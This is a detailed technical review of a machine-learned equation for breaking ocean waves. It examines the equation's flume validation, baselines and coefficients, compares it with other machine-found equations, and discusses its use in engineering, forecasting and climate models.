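Even a formula that gives good values of η_t can be useless for simulation if small errors grow at every time step. To check, Tang and colleagues used the breaking equation alone to advance a whole wave group in time. The calculation remained stable for more than five peak periods, and the total mass of water changed by less than 0.1 per cent.

The run lasted five periods, well over the length of a breaking event, but the group in it was not breaking. A smooth surface is much easier to handle than one with a steep front or a sudden drop. The run was also too short for the tall parts of the group to catch up with the low ones, which would take about 22 periods.

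The meaning of the 0.1 per cent change in mass depends on what counts as the total. If the total is all the water in a tank 66 metres long and 5 metres deep, 0.1 per cent is more water than five crests of the example wave hold above the still level (own working). If the total is only the water in the waves, 0.1 per cent is a much smaller amount. In either case, the form of the equation keeps the change small, so a small change is not evidence that the equation describes breaking correctly.

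### Filmed waves at Imperial College London

The flume is 27 metres long and 30 centimetres wide, and the team filled it with water to a depth of 0.7 metres. A hinged paddle at one end produced wave groups timed to break in front of the middle one of three cameras. At the other end, a second paddle and a curved metal slope absorbed the waves. In trials with regular waves, reflections were below about 3 per cent.

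The cameras filmed through the glass side of the flume and together covered more than 4 metres of it. They took 20 pictures per second, with each pixel covering less than a millimetre. Where the surface was smooth, a program found it by the sharpest change in brightness. Where the crest had overturned or foam and splashes hid the surface, someone traced it by hand in every frame, following the line between the air above and the mixture of water and bubbles below.

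Hand tracing was probably unavoidable, but it adds uncertainty where the equation needs testing. Tang and colleagues do not say how much two people's tracings of the same frame would differ. A difference of a few millimetres would hardly matter for the crest's position but could matter for its height.

The main test wave had a peak period of 1.2 seconds and a nominal amplitude of 83 millimetres. The second had a period of 1.3 seconds and an amplitude of 90 millimetres. Their periods and steepnesses (about 0.23 and 0.21, own working) were within the range of the training waves. The flume experiments therefore test the equation on real water, but not on waves larger or steeper than those in the simulations.

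In the preprint, Tang and colleagues compare the equation with the filmed surface of the main wave at 0, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5 seconds. They report "excellent agreement" at the start of breaking. Once splashing began, the equation still followed the movement of the bulk of the water but missed the small splashes, which the researchers expected because of how they had prepared the training data. They show the second wave throughout its breaking and say the equation also compares well with it.

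They give no error for either wave, so the strength of this evidence depends on which mistakes would be visible in a plot. The table shows how far the surface of the main wave would travel in half a second at different speeds (own calculation).

| Assumption | Speed | Distance in 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full breaking equation | 2.01 m/s | 1.01 m |
| Full equation, with the first term corrected for depth | 1.95 m/s | 0.97 m |
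| First term alone, without the depth correction | 1.87 m/s | 0.94 m |
| Crest slowed to 80 per cent of the first term's speed | 1.50 m/s | 0.75 m |

A crest travelling at 1.50 metres per second would finish about 26 centimetres behind the full equation's prediction, more than a tenth of a wavelength. That gap should be easy to see, so good agreement would rule out an error of this size. Removing the envelope term changes the final position by only 7 centimetres, or 3 per cent of a wavelength, which is easy to miss in a plot several metres wide. The cameras could measure this difference, so it would be useful to publish the error in the crest's position.

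Half a second is also too short to test whether it matters that the equation includes no energy loss. If breaking removed 20 per cent of the wave's energy per period, the crest would lose only about 4 millimetres of height in that time (own working). The second wave is a better test of this because the comparison lasts longer.

### How much did the measurements supply?

In the flume test, Tang and colleagues used the equation only inside the breaking region and took the rest of the surface from the film. They did this to avoid errors at the edges of the region, but it also meant that an error in the equation's prediction could not spread into the rest of the wave and come back later, because the measurements kept correcting the surrounding surface.

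The model takes 320 time steps per period, or about 13 steps between one picture and the next for the main wave (own working), so it needed surface heights at times between pictures. The preprint does not explain how the team filled these gaps. The team could have estimated the heights from the pictures before and after each step, but the later picture would contain information from the future, which a forecast would not have.

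The test also left out half of the combined model, because it used the film instead of the kinematic boundary condition where the wave was not breaking. Tang and colleagues report no test in which the model starts with a wave before it breaks and calculates what happens next without further measurements or simulated speeds.

Supplying the correct surface is a reasonable way to test the breaking equation as one component of a model. If the equation had failed even then, there would have been little point in building the complete model. But the results cannot show how accurate a complete model would be, or whether it would be as fast as Tang hopes.

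### Would a simpler formula do as well?

The kinematic boundary condition is a weak baseline because it no longer applies to the recorded surface of a breaking wave. A stronger baseline would be the first term of the breaking equation, −(g/ω_p) η_x, which follows from the standard theory of gentle waves and needs no machine learning. Tang and colleagues do not report testing this term alone.

The comparison matters because the second term is small. In the example wave, leaving it out changes the predicted η_t by about 7 per cent. Suppose the full equation's typical error is 30 per cent of η_t, and the extra 7 per cent is unrelated to the existing errors. Omitting the term would then raise the typical error only to 30.8 per cent and reduce the gain over the kinematic boundary condition from 45 to 43.5 per cent (own working). The equation could therefore show a large gain even without the term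 that the search added to existing theory.

DISCOVER's penalty for longer formulas gives some reason to think the second term helped, but the penalty can be very weak. With the standard scoring and a typical error of 0.5 metres per second, a second term needs to reduce the error by only about 3 per cent to raise the score (own working).

Two of Tang's slides give the second term a coefficient of 3.64 instead of 1.6, which raises further doubt about the term's size. Both slides are about simulating waves forward in time, and their heading includes the words "in progress". Waves of a different length cannot explain the change, because in the final version of the equation a coefficient of 3.64 would require a peak period of 0.55 seconds, much shorter than any in the training set (own working). The higher value may be a mistake or come from an abandoned trial. It is also possible that the coefficient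 that best matched η_t at separate points did not best reproduce the moving surface. Reporting the surface error for several values of the coefficient would show whether this was so.

The preprint also doesn't compare the equation with existing models of breaking. It could be compared with the machine-learning model described by MIT, which Debbie Eeltink and colleagues tuned with measurements from wave tanks, or with the eddy-viscosity model of Tian, Perlin and Choi, which the preprint cites. The eddy-viscosity model represents the effect of turbulence as extra friction in the water, and its developers tested it against laboratory waves in 2012.

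A fair comparison would start every model from the same unbroken wave and give it no further data. Researchers could then compare the crest's position and height, and the energy left in the wave, after one or two periods. The breaking equation might predict position well but energy badly, since it has no term for energy loss, while a tuned model could do the opposite. An engineer would need to know both results before choosing a model.

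### The researchers' reply and outside assessments

The formula also succeeded on waves from a different program, with different starting conditions. Tang and colleagues argue that this is strong evidence that it is "not a solution by coincidence" and does not merely happen to fit their own simulations. They acknowledge that simulations do not exactly reproduce real waves, and offer the flume test and their checks on the simulation's accuracy as partial answers.

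These tests are good evidence that the equation's fit is not a coincidence. Errors specific to Basilisk would not appear in a potential-flow program, and neither program's errors would appear in a real flume. A formula that had only fitted quirks of the training data would probably have failed at least one of the tests.

The reply is less effective against the possibility that the equation works mainly because of its first term. Standard theory already explains why a wave's shape moves forward at about g/ω_p, in any program and in a real flume. That term should therefore make the equation succeed in all three settings, whether or not the second term is right. In their summary, the researchers say cautiously that the equation shows "some predictive ability" on unseen data. They express more confidence in the general approach.

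The tests were also only partly independent. The potential-flow simulations and flume waves were not used to find the equation, but the data came from McAllister, Cao and Callaghan, who co-wrote the preprint. This is normal in a collaboration and does not make the data suspect, but no outside group has checked the equation in any of the tests described here.

Searches found no independent replication, published review or outside comment on the equation from 2025 or 2026. The University of Manchester's profile of Tang lists no journal version, but it shows only selected publications and could easily omit a recent paper. The profile's one press item is about rogue waves. Hao Xu's machine-found equation is not an independent replication, because it has a different form and Times Higher Education names Tang, Chen, Cao and Callaghan among that paper's contributors.

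Checking the equation would take much less work than finding it. An outside group could simulate a few new breaking waves, at about three days each, and fit the two coefficients again, without repeating the search or all 225 simulations. With the same data, it could also test the first term alone. It could run some of these checks on McAllister and colleagues' published simulations instead of new ones, at least up to the moment when the jet lands.

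## How does it compare with other equations found by machine?

The closest comparison is with Hao Xu's machine-found equation for breaking waves, which Tang also worked on. Xu, Chen and colleagues published it in November 2025 in *Generative discovery of partial differential equations by learning from math handbooks*. They used measurements of real waves instead of simulations, and only up to the moment when breaking begins. Their equation is

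η_t = c₁ η_x + c₂ η_xxx + c₃ (η²)_xxx

Here η_xxx is the third derivative of the surface elevation along the wave, and the last term is the third derivative of the squared elevation. Distances and heights are in wavelengths and times are in peak periods, so the three coefficients have no units.

The use of real waves also helps to identify the equation that Manchester announced. The term "digital twin" loosely describes the preprint's simulations but would not fit filmed waves at all, which strengthens the case for the preprint. The term is not conclusive, though, because two of the Ningbo institutions listed on Xu's paper have "Digital Twin" in their names.

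### Learning from 221 textbook equations

Xu's program, EqGPT, has the same design as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. EqGPT predicts the next symbol in an equation rather than the next word in a text.

The researchers' training material came from 221 equations in a textbook on nonlinear partial differential equations, which relate rates of change in time to rates of change in space. They removed the coefficients from each equation and split the remaining structures into a set of 56 symbols, including operations such as + and × and whole terms such as u_t and u_xx. Burgers' equation, a standard model of shocks, becomes u_t + u × u_x + u_xx. Because the order of terms doesn't affect an equation, they wrote each one in 32 shuffled versions, which gave 7,072 "sentences".

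EqGPT learns from these sentences how likely each possible symbol is to come next. After "u ×", for example, u_x is a likely choice because the product u u_x appears in many textbook equations. DISCOVER, the program used to find the breaking equation, starts without any training on existing equations.

EqGPT then generates 400 equations, mostly by following the learned probabilities but choosing a symbol at random a fifth of the time. It gives each equation coefficients and a score, much as DISCOVER does. The program trains briefly on the ten best equations and starts again. After five rounds it has generated about 2,000 equations, compared with DISCOVER's 150,000 for the breaking equation (own calculation). On one difficult textbook equation, DISCOVER needed nearly 20 minutes, while EqGPT usually finished such tests in tens of seconds. The researchers had removed the right answer from EqGPT's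 training material before each test.

The unusual term (η²)_xxx came from the textbook's chapter on compactons, solitary waves that drop to exactly zero outside a limited stretch. The chapter treats compactons as a mathematical curiosity, and Xu and colleagues say that researchers would have struggled to think of the term for water waves. The program found a new use for a term that a mathematician had already conceived of, although a Times Higher Education article about EqGPT refers to "equations we have never conceived of".

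### Twelve waves in a flume

The measurements came from 12 wave groups filmed in the Imperial College flume, with gaps where the tank's columns blocked the cameras' view. The footage gave 4.6 million data points, about 380,000 per wave group.

A separate neural network fitted a smooth surface to each experiment, and the program calculated the derivatives from that surface. Smoothing matters a great deal for a third derivative. A false ripple in the recorded surface, a tenth as long as the main wave and a thousandth as high, would change the slope by only 1 per cent of the main wave's slope, but its third derivative would be as large as the main wave's. On a wave with an amplitude of 83 millimetres, that ripple would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high (own working).

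EqGPT searched for a single structure that fitted all 12 experiments well on average, but it fitted the coefficients to each experiment separately, giving 36 coefficients in all (own calculation). Xu and colleagues say the coefficients "may be slightly different" for different starting conditions. Because the units already account for each wave's length and period, the remaining differences must come from something else, such as steepness or the mix of wavelengths. Anyone using the equation for a new wave would first have to find the coefficients for that wave.

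When the researchers ran the equation forward in time, it followed the filmed surface closely. But they had used all 12 experiments to choose its form, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with unseen waves. A review of the field, *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), treats the result as a step from recovering known equations to scientific discovery, but does not add a new test of the equation.

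### Can both equations be right?

The two equations are easier to compare in the same units. If lengths are measured in wavelengths and times in peak periods, the breaking equation becomes η_t = −η_x − 2B η_x (own working).

| | Breaking equation | Xu's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Form | η_t = −η_x − 2B η_x | η_t = c₁ η_x + c₂ η_xxx + c₃ (η²)_xxx |
| Data | 45 simulated wave groups | 12 filmed wave groups |
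| Stage | After the kinematic boundary condition fails | Up to the start of breaking |
| Variables | Surface elevation and its envelope | Surface elevation only |
| Coefficients | The same for every wave | Fitted to each experiment |
| Speed of a wave group | The same as its crests | Can differ from its crests |

Both equations contain a term that carries the surface forward in proportion to its slope, and neither contains the water's velocity. They differ in the terms that modify this movement.

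In standard theory, the crests of a deep-water wave at the peak frequency travel at a speed of 1 in these units, and a narrow-band group travels at half that speed. Xu's first two terms reproduce both speeds only if their coefficients, c₁ and c₂, are −1.25 and about −0.0063. With these values, the terms are also reasonably accurate for neighbouring wavelengths. For a wave with a wavenumber 20 per cent above the peak, they give a speed of 0.89, compared with the correct value of 0.91. The breaking equation gives that wave the same speed as the peak component (own working).

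The squared term adds a wave of half the length, which can sharpen the crests and flatten the troughs. A c₃ of about 0.03 would match the sharpening in Stokes's theory (own working). The paper's supplement lists the fitted coefficients for each experiment, so readers can compare them with these three values. If the two sets are close, Xu's equation is mainly a compact version of known wave theory. Large differences could reflect something specific to waves that are about to break.

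Both equations can therefore be approximately right, each for a different stage. Before breaking, a crest grows as the component waves of the group come together, which requires dispersion. Xu's equation includes dispersion in its second term. The breaking equation has almost no dispersion and keeps the height of every crest fixed, so it could not describe the approach to breaking.

The two may even be linked by a smooth transition. With the coefficients above, the squared term partly cancels the dispersion term at a high crest, by about a third in a wave of steepness 0.23 (own calculation). Dispersion would then weaken as a crest grows and vanish once the wave breaks, when the breaking equation takes over. This possibility depends on c₃ being positive.

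Both equations should give similar results for the same wave at the start of breaking, where the two stages meet. Researchers could test this by running both on one filmed wave from the flume to see when Xu's equation stops working and whether the breaking equation has started working by then. Xu's data and code are public, and Tang and colleagues used waves from the same flume to check the breaking equation.

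### Why data do not settle on a single equation

Even perfect data can fit several equations if the waves are too similar. For a cosine wave of wavelength 1, the third derivative is −39.5 times the slope. The formulas η_t = −η_x and η_t = −1.25 η_x − 0.0063 η_xxx then give the same answer at every point, as do infinitely many others. Only waves of different lengths can distinguish them (own working). A wave group contains a range of lengths, but if that range is narrow, the program will have difficulty telling the equations apart.

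In Tang's slides, the second term of the breaking equation sometimes contains |B|, the size of the envelope, and sometimes |U|, which Tang does not define. The coefficient is about 1.6 in both versions. If U were the envelope of the water's speed, the coefficient should be only about 0.25 to 0.5 for the simulated waves, so U is probably another name for B. But in a gentle wave, the envelope of the water's speed is ω_p times the envelope of the surface, so a formula with one would fit almost as well as a formula with the other (own working). The choice affects the physical interpretation, because Tang and colleagues argue for decoupling partly on the grounds that the equation contains no water speeds.

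The terms available to each program also limited its search. DISCOVER could not have produced Xu's equation, and EqGPT had no direct way to find the breaking equation because it worked from the surface elevation without the envelope. Each program found the best formula among those it tried, so neither search shows that the other team's formula fits worse. A fairer comparison would fit all the terms from both equations to the same waves.

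The scoring rule matters too. EqGPT multiplies R², the share of the variation that a formula explains, by a factor that falls as the number of terms rises:

Reward = (1 − α log₁₀ N) × R²

N is the number of terms, including the one on the left. Xu and colleagues set the penalty strength α between 0.2 and 1 in different tests of the program. At 0.2, moving from three terms to four improves the score if R² rises by more than 2.8 per cent. At 1, R² has to rise by more than 31 per cent, which is impossible if the three-term formula already explains over 76 per cent of the variation (own working). The program could therefore produce a longer or shorter equation from the same data, depending on the α that the researchers choose.

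Most formulas fit the data badly and can be ruled out, so the choice of equation isn't arbitrary. But several may remain, and they can give very different predictions for waves unlike those used to find them.

### Earlier models without a readable formula

This problem mattered less for earlier machine-learning models of breaking waves, because their developers wanted accurate predictions more than a single correct formula. In 2022, Eeltink and colleagues kept an existing set of equations for unbroken waves and trained a neural network on wave-tank measurements to correct the equations' results when waves broke. According to MIT, this improved predictions of the waves' steepness, energy and frequency.

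Liu, Eeltink, van den Bremer and Adcock followed in 2024 with a machine-learning method for adding breaking to envelope-type models, which track the height of a wave group as a whole instead of calculating every crest.

The corrections are spread across the many internal numbers of a neural network, and a physicist who inspects those numbers cannot read off a rule for how the surface moves. The breaking equation has only two terms, so a physicist can easily see that it moves crests and groups at the same speed and has no term for lost energy. Finding similar faults in a neural network would take many trial runs.

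The older approach has an advantage for prediction, though. The tank measurements included the energy the waves lost in breaking, so the network could learn to account for it. An engineer who needs the wave height after breaking may prefer the network's accurate correction, even though nobody can interpret it, to a clear formula that leaves out the loss.

### An equation that people could derive afterwards

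A derivation can help to choose between formulas that fit equally well, as the turbulence equation from the University of Chicago shows. In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) looked for a closure, a formula that uses the larger flow to estimate the effect of eddies too small for a simulation's grid to show. The work appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in February 2026.

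The researchers simulated four kinds of two-dimensional turbulence in full detail, then blurred the results to imitate a coarse grid. A regression program chose terms from a library of 930. It needed only 100 snapshots for training, with another 20 for testing.

Earlier searches of this kind repeatedly produced the same short formula. It matched the forces from the missing eddies very well, with a correlation above 0.9, but simulations that used it became unstable. The formula transferred no energy between small and large eddies.

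Jakhar and colleagues therefore required the formula to match the energy transfer as well as the forces. With the same 930 terms, the program added a second term to the old formula. The correlation rose to about 0.99. Simulations reproduced the frequency of extreme events and remained stable as long as the grid was fine enough to capture most of the swirling motion. However, the formula accounted for only about 62 per cent of the energy transfer.

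The researchers then derived both terms by hand. If the water's speed changes at a steady rate s across a stretch of width Δ, the average of the squared speed is larger than the square of the average speed by s²Δ²/12 (own working). A coarse grid misses this difference, and the formula's first term restores it. The second term, with a coefficient of Δ⁴/288, accounts for variation in the rate of change. Both coefficients depend only on Δ, the width of the blurring, so neither needs adjusting for a new flow.

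Jakhar and colleagues write that someone could have derived the formula decades ago, but nobody had pursued the second term because the first seemed to lead nowhere. They recognised the connection only after the search. Hassanzadeh told UChicago News that "just throwing data at an algorithm may not be enough".

In the breaking equation, only the propagation term and its correction for shallower water have a comparable derivation. That derivation applies to orderly waves and does not explain why the term should still work after the crest has overturned. The first term of Xu's equation has the same theoretical basis.

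The envelope term has no derivation, so theory does not explain why the extra speed should be proportional to the envelope or why the coefficient should be 1/π. Simulations show a separation between the crest and the fastest water, but the formula does not follow from it. Tang and colleagues also have not derived the smaller terms they left out or estimated how large those terms are during breaking.

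A derivation would be harder than in the turbulence case. Blurring a flow is a precise mathematical operation whose effects can be expanded term by term, but there is no such standard expansion for taking the highest water at each position and then the median of five runs. A better starting point might be the total depth of water at each position, excluding trapped air. Throughout breaking, that depth changes only when the flow in from one side differs from the flow out on the other (own working).

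The change that led to the Chicago result would be easier to copy. DISCOVER scored formulas only on how well they predicted η_t, much as the earlier turbulence searches were based only on the forces. Tang and colleagues could repeat their search on the existing simulations and also require each formula to reproduce the energy lost in breaking. If the search still produced the same two terms, the case for them would be stronger, but it might well produce a third term too.

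## What could the equation be used for?

The breaking equation is best suited to fast simulations of individual waves, which engineers need to calculate the forces on ships, platforms and wind turbines. Ocean forecasts and climate models cannot use it directly, because they track the energy of the waves rather than the shape of the surface. Tang's slides link breaking waves to offshore wind, wave energy, floating solar panels, storms and the carbon cycle, but applying the equation to any of these would take at least one further step.

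### Simulating individual waves

A phase-resolved model calculates the height of the water at every point, so it shows where each crest is at each moment. (A wave's phase is its position in its cycle.) Engineers need this detail to work out what happens when a particular wave hits a structure. The fastest models of this type use potential-flow theory. They are much faster than models that include friction but cannot simulate breaking waves, according to *New Generation Modelling Suite for the Survivability of Wave Energy Convertors*, a project summary from UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

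The breaking equation could fill this gap if the combined model got water speeds from its own source instead of a full simulation.

A three-hour storm with ten-second waves contains about 1,080 waves, and designers have to consider many storms. If Tang's target of two minutes on a desktop computer applied to each breaker, a thousand breakers would take about 33 hours. Full two-dimensional simulations of the same breakers, at three days each, would take more than eight years if run one after another (own working).

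### From the surface to the force

An engineer also has to know how the water inside the wave is moving. The usual starting point for a cylinder, such as the foundation of a wind turbine, is the Morison equation:

F = ρ C_m (πD²/4) (du/dt) + ½ ρ C_d D u|u|

F is the force per metre of the cylinder's length, ρ is the density of water, D is the cylinder's diameter and u is the water's horizontal speed. C_m and C_d are coefficients that come from experiments. The surface elevation does not appear in the equation, although it determines how much of the cylinder is under water.

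For a foundation eight metres across in a ten-second wave with an amplitude of five metres, gentle-wave theory gives a top water speed near the surface of 3.1 metres per second and a greatest acceleration there of 2.0 metres per second squared. With typical coefficients of 2 for C_m and 1 for C_d, the acceleration term reaches about 200 kilonewtons per metre and the speed term about 40 (own working). Most of the force therefore depends on the water's acceleration, which the breaking equation does not give.

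In a gentle wave, engineers can work out the water's speed and acceleration from the shape of the surface. This may no longer be possible in a breaking wave. If Tang and colleagues are right that the surface decouples from the water's velocity, the surface shape is less useful for estimating the force when the force is greatest.

A breaking crest can also slam into a structure within a fraction of a second. The pressure grows roughly with the square of the water's speed, so a 10 per cent error in speed becomes a 21 per cent error in pressure (own working). The equation gives the speed of the wave's shape, which can differ from the speed of the water in the jet. The recorded surface leaves out the underside of the jet, so it does not show whether the structure would be hit by a thick mass of water or a thin sheet with air behind it.

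Designers may not need every detail of the impact, though. UKRI's *Severe Storm Wave Loads on Offshore Wind Turbine Foundations (SEA-SWALLOWS)* describes a project led by the University of Bath to develop fast methods for calculating these loads. The project team says that for structures that sway when a wave hits them, it is generally enough to know the total impulse and where it acts. Impulse is force added up over time, so ten meganewtons for 0.05 seconds gives the same impulse as five for 0.1 seconds (own working). A model that omits small splashes could therefore still be useful, provided it gave the mass and speed of the water that hits the structure.

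The SEA-SWALLOWS team also rewrote an existing theory of wave forces on cylinders so that it needs the water's motion only at the surface. An approximate version needs only the surface elevation. The new formulas agreed well with the original theory in both deep and shallow water. Combining the approximate version with the breaking equation would give a force directly from the surface, but researchers would first have to test it against measured forces from breaking waves.

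Tang and colleagues propose a different next step, a formula for the strength of a breaker that uses only surface information. Existing measures require knowing how the water underneath moves, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers expect the new measure to improve predictions of impact forces on offshore structures and renewable energy devices.

Wave energy converters and floating solar panels add another complication because they move with the water and create waves of their own. None of the waves used to find or test the equation met a structure. A practical approach would be to use a fast model based on the equation for the open water around a device, and a full simulation close to it. The fast model would supply the incoming waves, and researchers would have to make sure the two models exchanged the right amounts of water and energy at the boundary between them.

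### Why ocean forecasts cannot use it directly

Following every wave across an ocean would take far too much computation. With 20 points per wavelength, a grid for ten-second waves would have points about eight metres apart. Covering the world's oceans at that spacing would take more than five trillion points (own working).

Forecasters use spectral models instead. At each point on a much coarser grid, these models store the spectrum, which is how much energy the waves carry at each frequency and in each direction. A ship's captain can learn from it how high the waves will typically be, but not when a particular crest will arrive.

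The energy in a spectral model changes as waves travel and through three main processes. Wind adds energy, waves exchange energy among different frequencies and directions, and breaking removes it. One formula for breaking near the coast, set out in *Bayesian optimization for re-analysis and calibration of extreme sea state events* (2026), is

Q = −48√π b³ f_c (2m₀)^(5/2) F / (H_m⁴ h)

Q is the rate at which breaking changes the energy F at one frequency and direction. Here h is the depth, H_m is the greatest wave height the depth allows, f_c is a typical frequency and m₀ is the average squared surface elevation. Users adjust the coefficient b, usually between 0.8 and 1.5, to fit measurements.

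In water 5 metres deep, with H_m at 3 metres, f_c at 0.1 per second and b at 1, waves with a significant height (4√m₀) of 2 metres lose about 0.4 per cent of their energy per second. At a significant height of 3 metres, they lose 2.8 per cent. Varying b across its usual range changes the result almost as much, by a factor of more than six (own working).

The breaking equation requires the slope at a particular point, which this formula does not include. A program cannot recover that slope from the spectrum, because countless different surfaces have the same spectrum. The breaking equation also has no term for energy loss, the one quantity a spectral model needs from a description of breaking.

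E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate-modelling project, describes a machine-learned part for a spectral wave model in *Using AI to enable improved physics in an Ocean Wave model* (2026). Its researchers worked on the exchange of energy among waves, not on breaking. An accurate method for calculating this exchange already existed but was too slow for forecasting, so forecasters had relied for decades on a less accurate one.

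The researchers trained a neural network to copy the accurate method. The network takes in the whole spectrum, the speeds at which wave energy travels and the depth of the water, and gives the resulting change in energy throughout the spectrum. The researchers trained it on data from a simulation of the world's oceans in 2010, then tested it inside the wave model for 2020. The network was up to seven times as accurate as the rough method in some regions. It took about 4 per cent longer than the rough method and was up to 136 times as fast as the accurate one. Earlier networks had made the wave model unstable, but this one did not.

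A breaking formula for the same wave model would have to take in a spectrum and calculate the energy lost at each frequency and in each direction. The breaking equation could help researchers develop one indirectly. They could use it in a fast phase-resolved model to simulate thousands of random seas, measure how much energy the breakers removed, and fit a formula to the results. This would work only if the simulated waves lost the right amount of energy.

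Data for checking this already exist. Cao, Padilla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking-induced energy dissipation of surface gravity waves at varying scales*, measured the energy of wave groups in the Imperial College flume before and after they broke. They accounted for energy that waves lose without breaking, for example through friction with the walls. In earlier studies, breaking removed from about 1 per cent to tens of per cent of a group's energy. Researchers could simulate the same wave groups with a model and compare the predicted losses with the measured ones.

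Machine learning may also make a separate formula for breaking less important in ocean forecasting. In *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts presents a prototype that predicts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean together. The prototype learns from data how these affect one another, so it may not need an equation for breaking.

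Climate models are even further from using the equation. According to Meteorological Technology International, some have only begun to include waves in the open ocean, and they still leave out breaking at the coast. The WAVECLIM project, which the National Oceanography Centre (2025) runs with University College London and the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay, aims to add coastal breaking. Its researchers plan to record breakers with lasers, drones and paired cameras, then use the data to train machine-learning models for use in climate models.

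To model the carbon cycle, climate researchers need to estimate how much gas passes between the air and the sea. Bubbles carry some of that gas, but they were deliberately excluded from the data used to find the breaking equation. Researchers would therefore need a second formula linking the motion of the surface to the amount of air a breaking wave traps, and a way to average the result over large areas of sea.

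### Waves that cross

The equation's range is narrow even for simulating individual waves. Tang's slides describe the model as "Only for 2d deep water spilling breakers so far". Real seas often contain waves from several directions. *Three-dimensional wave breaking* (McAllister, Draycott and colleagues, 2024) cites a reconstruction of Mediterranean waves from 1979 to 2015 in which 39 per cent of the spectra had two separate peaks.

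The researchers' own experiments, in a circular tank that can send waves in any direction, showed that widely spread waves can become twice as steep before they break. The spread of directions also affected how the waves broke. Waves travelling in similar directions overturned forwards, while waves meeting nearly head-on threw water upwards in a vertical jet. Between these extremes, vertical jets formed along a fast-moving crest.

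The most widely spread waves kept growing after they began to break. The team produced waves 80 per cent steeper than those that had just begun to break, and four times as steep as one-directional waves at the start of breaking. Ton van den Bremer, one of the researchers, said in the University of Manchester's account that such a wave "can keep growing".

The breaking equation cannot describe the head-on case. Two equal waves moving in opposite directions form a standing wave, which rises and falls without travelling. Twice in each cycle the surface is flat for an instant, while the water is moving up or down at its fastest. The slope is then zero everywhere, so the equation gives no movement (own working).

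The breaking classifier would also be less reliable for crossing waves. McAllister and colleagues' results suggest that the steepest slope before breaking rises from about 0.58 for waves travelling one way to 1 for standing waves. The simplified classifier has a limit of 0.63, so it would mark some unbroken crossing waves as breaking. The full classifier uses the change in the water's speed along the wave. In a standing wave, the water stops for an instant when the crest is highest, so the full classifier would give zero there, however steep the crest was (own working).

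For waves with only a small spread of directions, Tang and colleagues expect what they found to remain useful, with extra terms. In three dimensions, the kinematic boundary condition becomes

η_t = −u η_x − v η_y + w

where v is the water's sideways speed and η_y is the slope in that direction. A new breaking equation would probably also need η_y. Finding it would require much more computation. At three weeks per simulation, another 225 runs would take almost 13 years one after another (own working), although a computing centre could run many at once.

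Crossing waves matter for forecasting and design too. UKRI's *EPSRC-SFI: Wave Breaking in Crossing Seas* describes a project by Oxford, Edinburgh, Manchester and University College Dublin that aimed to put new rules for wave breaking into forecasting tools and offshore design guidelines. McAllister and colleagues' rule suits forecasting better than the breaking equation because it uses the spread of wave directions to predict the steepness at which waves break. One of the researchers' two measures of spread is already a standard output of two major spectral models.

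### Waves near the shore

A rising seabed slows waves. In water five metres deep, a ten-second wave travels at about 6.8 metres per second instead of 15.6, and its length shrinks from 156 to 68 metres (own working). This concentrates its energy in a shorter stretch of water, so the wave grows taller.

Tang and colleagues' depth correction gives the right basic speed for this wave but does not reproduce how its front steepens. In shallow water, the crest travels faster than the trough because the water beneath it is deeper. If the crest is one metre above the still level and the trough one metre below, shallow-water theory gives speeds of about 9.0 and 4.8 metres per second, so the crest quickly gains on the trough ahead. The breaking equation adds the same 0.2 metres per second to both speeds because the envelope is the same at both points (own working).

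The slope of the seabed also affects the shape of the breaker. *Surf's Up*, an article by Jacobs from the University of California San Diego, describes a study that Kanoa Pick and Falk Feddersen published in July 2026. They simulated single waves running up seabeds of different slopes. Steep seabeds produced larger overturning waves with thicker jets than gentle ones did. Pick and Feddersen could predict the size, shape and angle of the overturning part from the seabed's slope and the wave's height offshore.

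The breaking equation does not include the slope of the seabed or describe the jet. Tang and colleagues expect that waves near the shore will need separate treatments for the overturning and impact stages, because these are much more distinct there than in spilling breakers.

### Wind and currents

Most ocean waves break under wind, but the simulations included none. Cao and colleagues measured energy loss under winds equivalent to 3 and 6 metres per second at a height of ten metres, blowing in the same direction as the waves. The waves broke earlier and lost a smaller share of their energy than without wind. Other studies disagree about this effect, with one set of simulations finding no significant difference in the energy lost. A model for the open sea would need testing in wind before anyone could rely on its predictions of energy loss.

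Currents change the speed of the surface more directly. The crests of a ten-second wave, timed from a fixed post, move at about 15.6 metres per second without a current and 17.6 with a current of one metre per second behind them. This 12 per cent increase is larger than the 7 per cent that the envelope term added in the earlier example (own working). An engineer could correct for a steady current, but waves often meet currents that vary from place to place, which can also make the waves steeper.

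### Follow-up work

The closest follow-up is a doctoral project that Tang offered in May 2025 with Samuel Draycott and Peter Stansby, also at Manchester. According to the University of Manchester's *PhD Studentship* (2025), it would use symbolic regression to improve NewWave theory, a standard way of estimating the shape of an extreme wave. The student would look for terms that account for breaking and for waves spreading in several directions. The project would also extend the theory to the speed of the water at different depths, which engineers need to calculate loads. Applications closed in November 2025, but the university's profile of Tang does not list a student for the project.

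The profile lists a doctoral project, begun in 2025, on AI models of the ocean for offshore renewable energy, which Tang supervises with Draycott and others. It lists no project specifically on three-dimensional or shallow-water breaking. Matt Turner of the University of Surrey received £96,000 for a one-year project starting in early 2026 on a theory of three-dimensional breaking in water of limited depth, according to the university's *Project of Matt Turner on breaking 3D water waves funded by EPSRC* (2025). The grant's title refers to internal waves, which travel within a fluid rather than along its surface, so the results may not apply directly to breakers at sea.

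The extensions that Tang and colleagues propose include one for shallow water and one for crossing waves. The shallow-water version would be much easier to attempt, because the team could keep using two-dimensional simulations and add a sloping bed to the tank. The search program would also need the local depth and the slope of the bed as inputs, which it did not have the first time.
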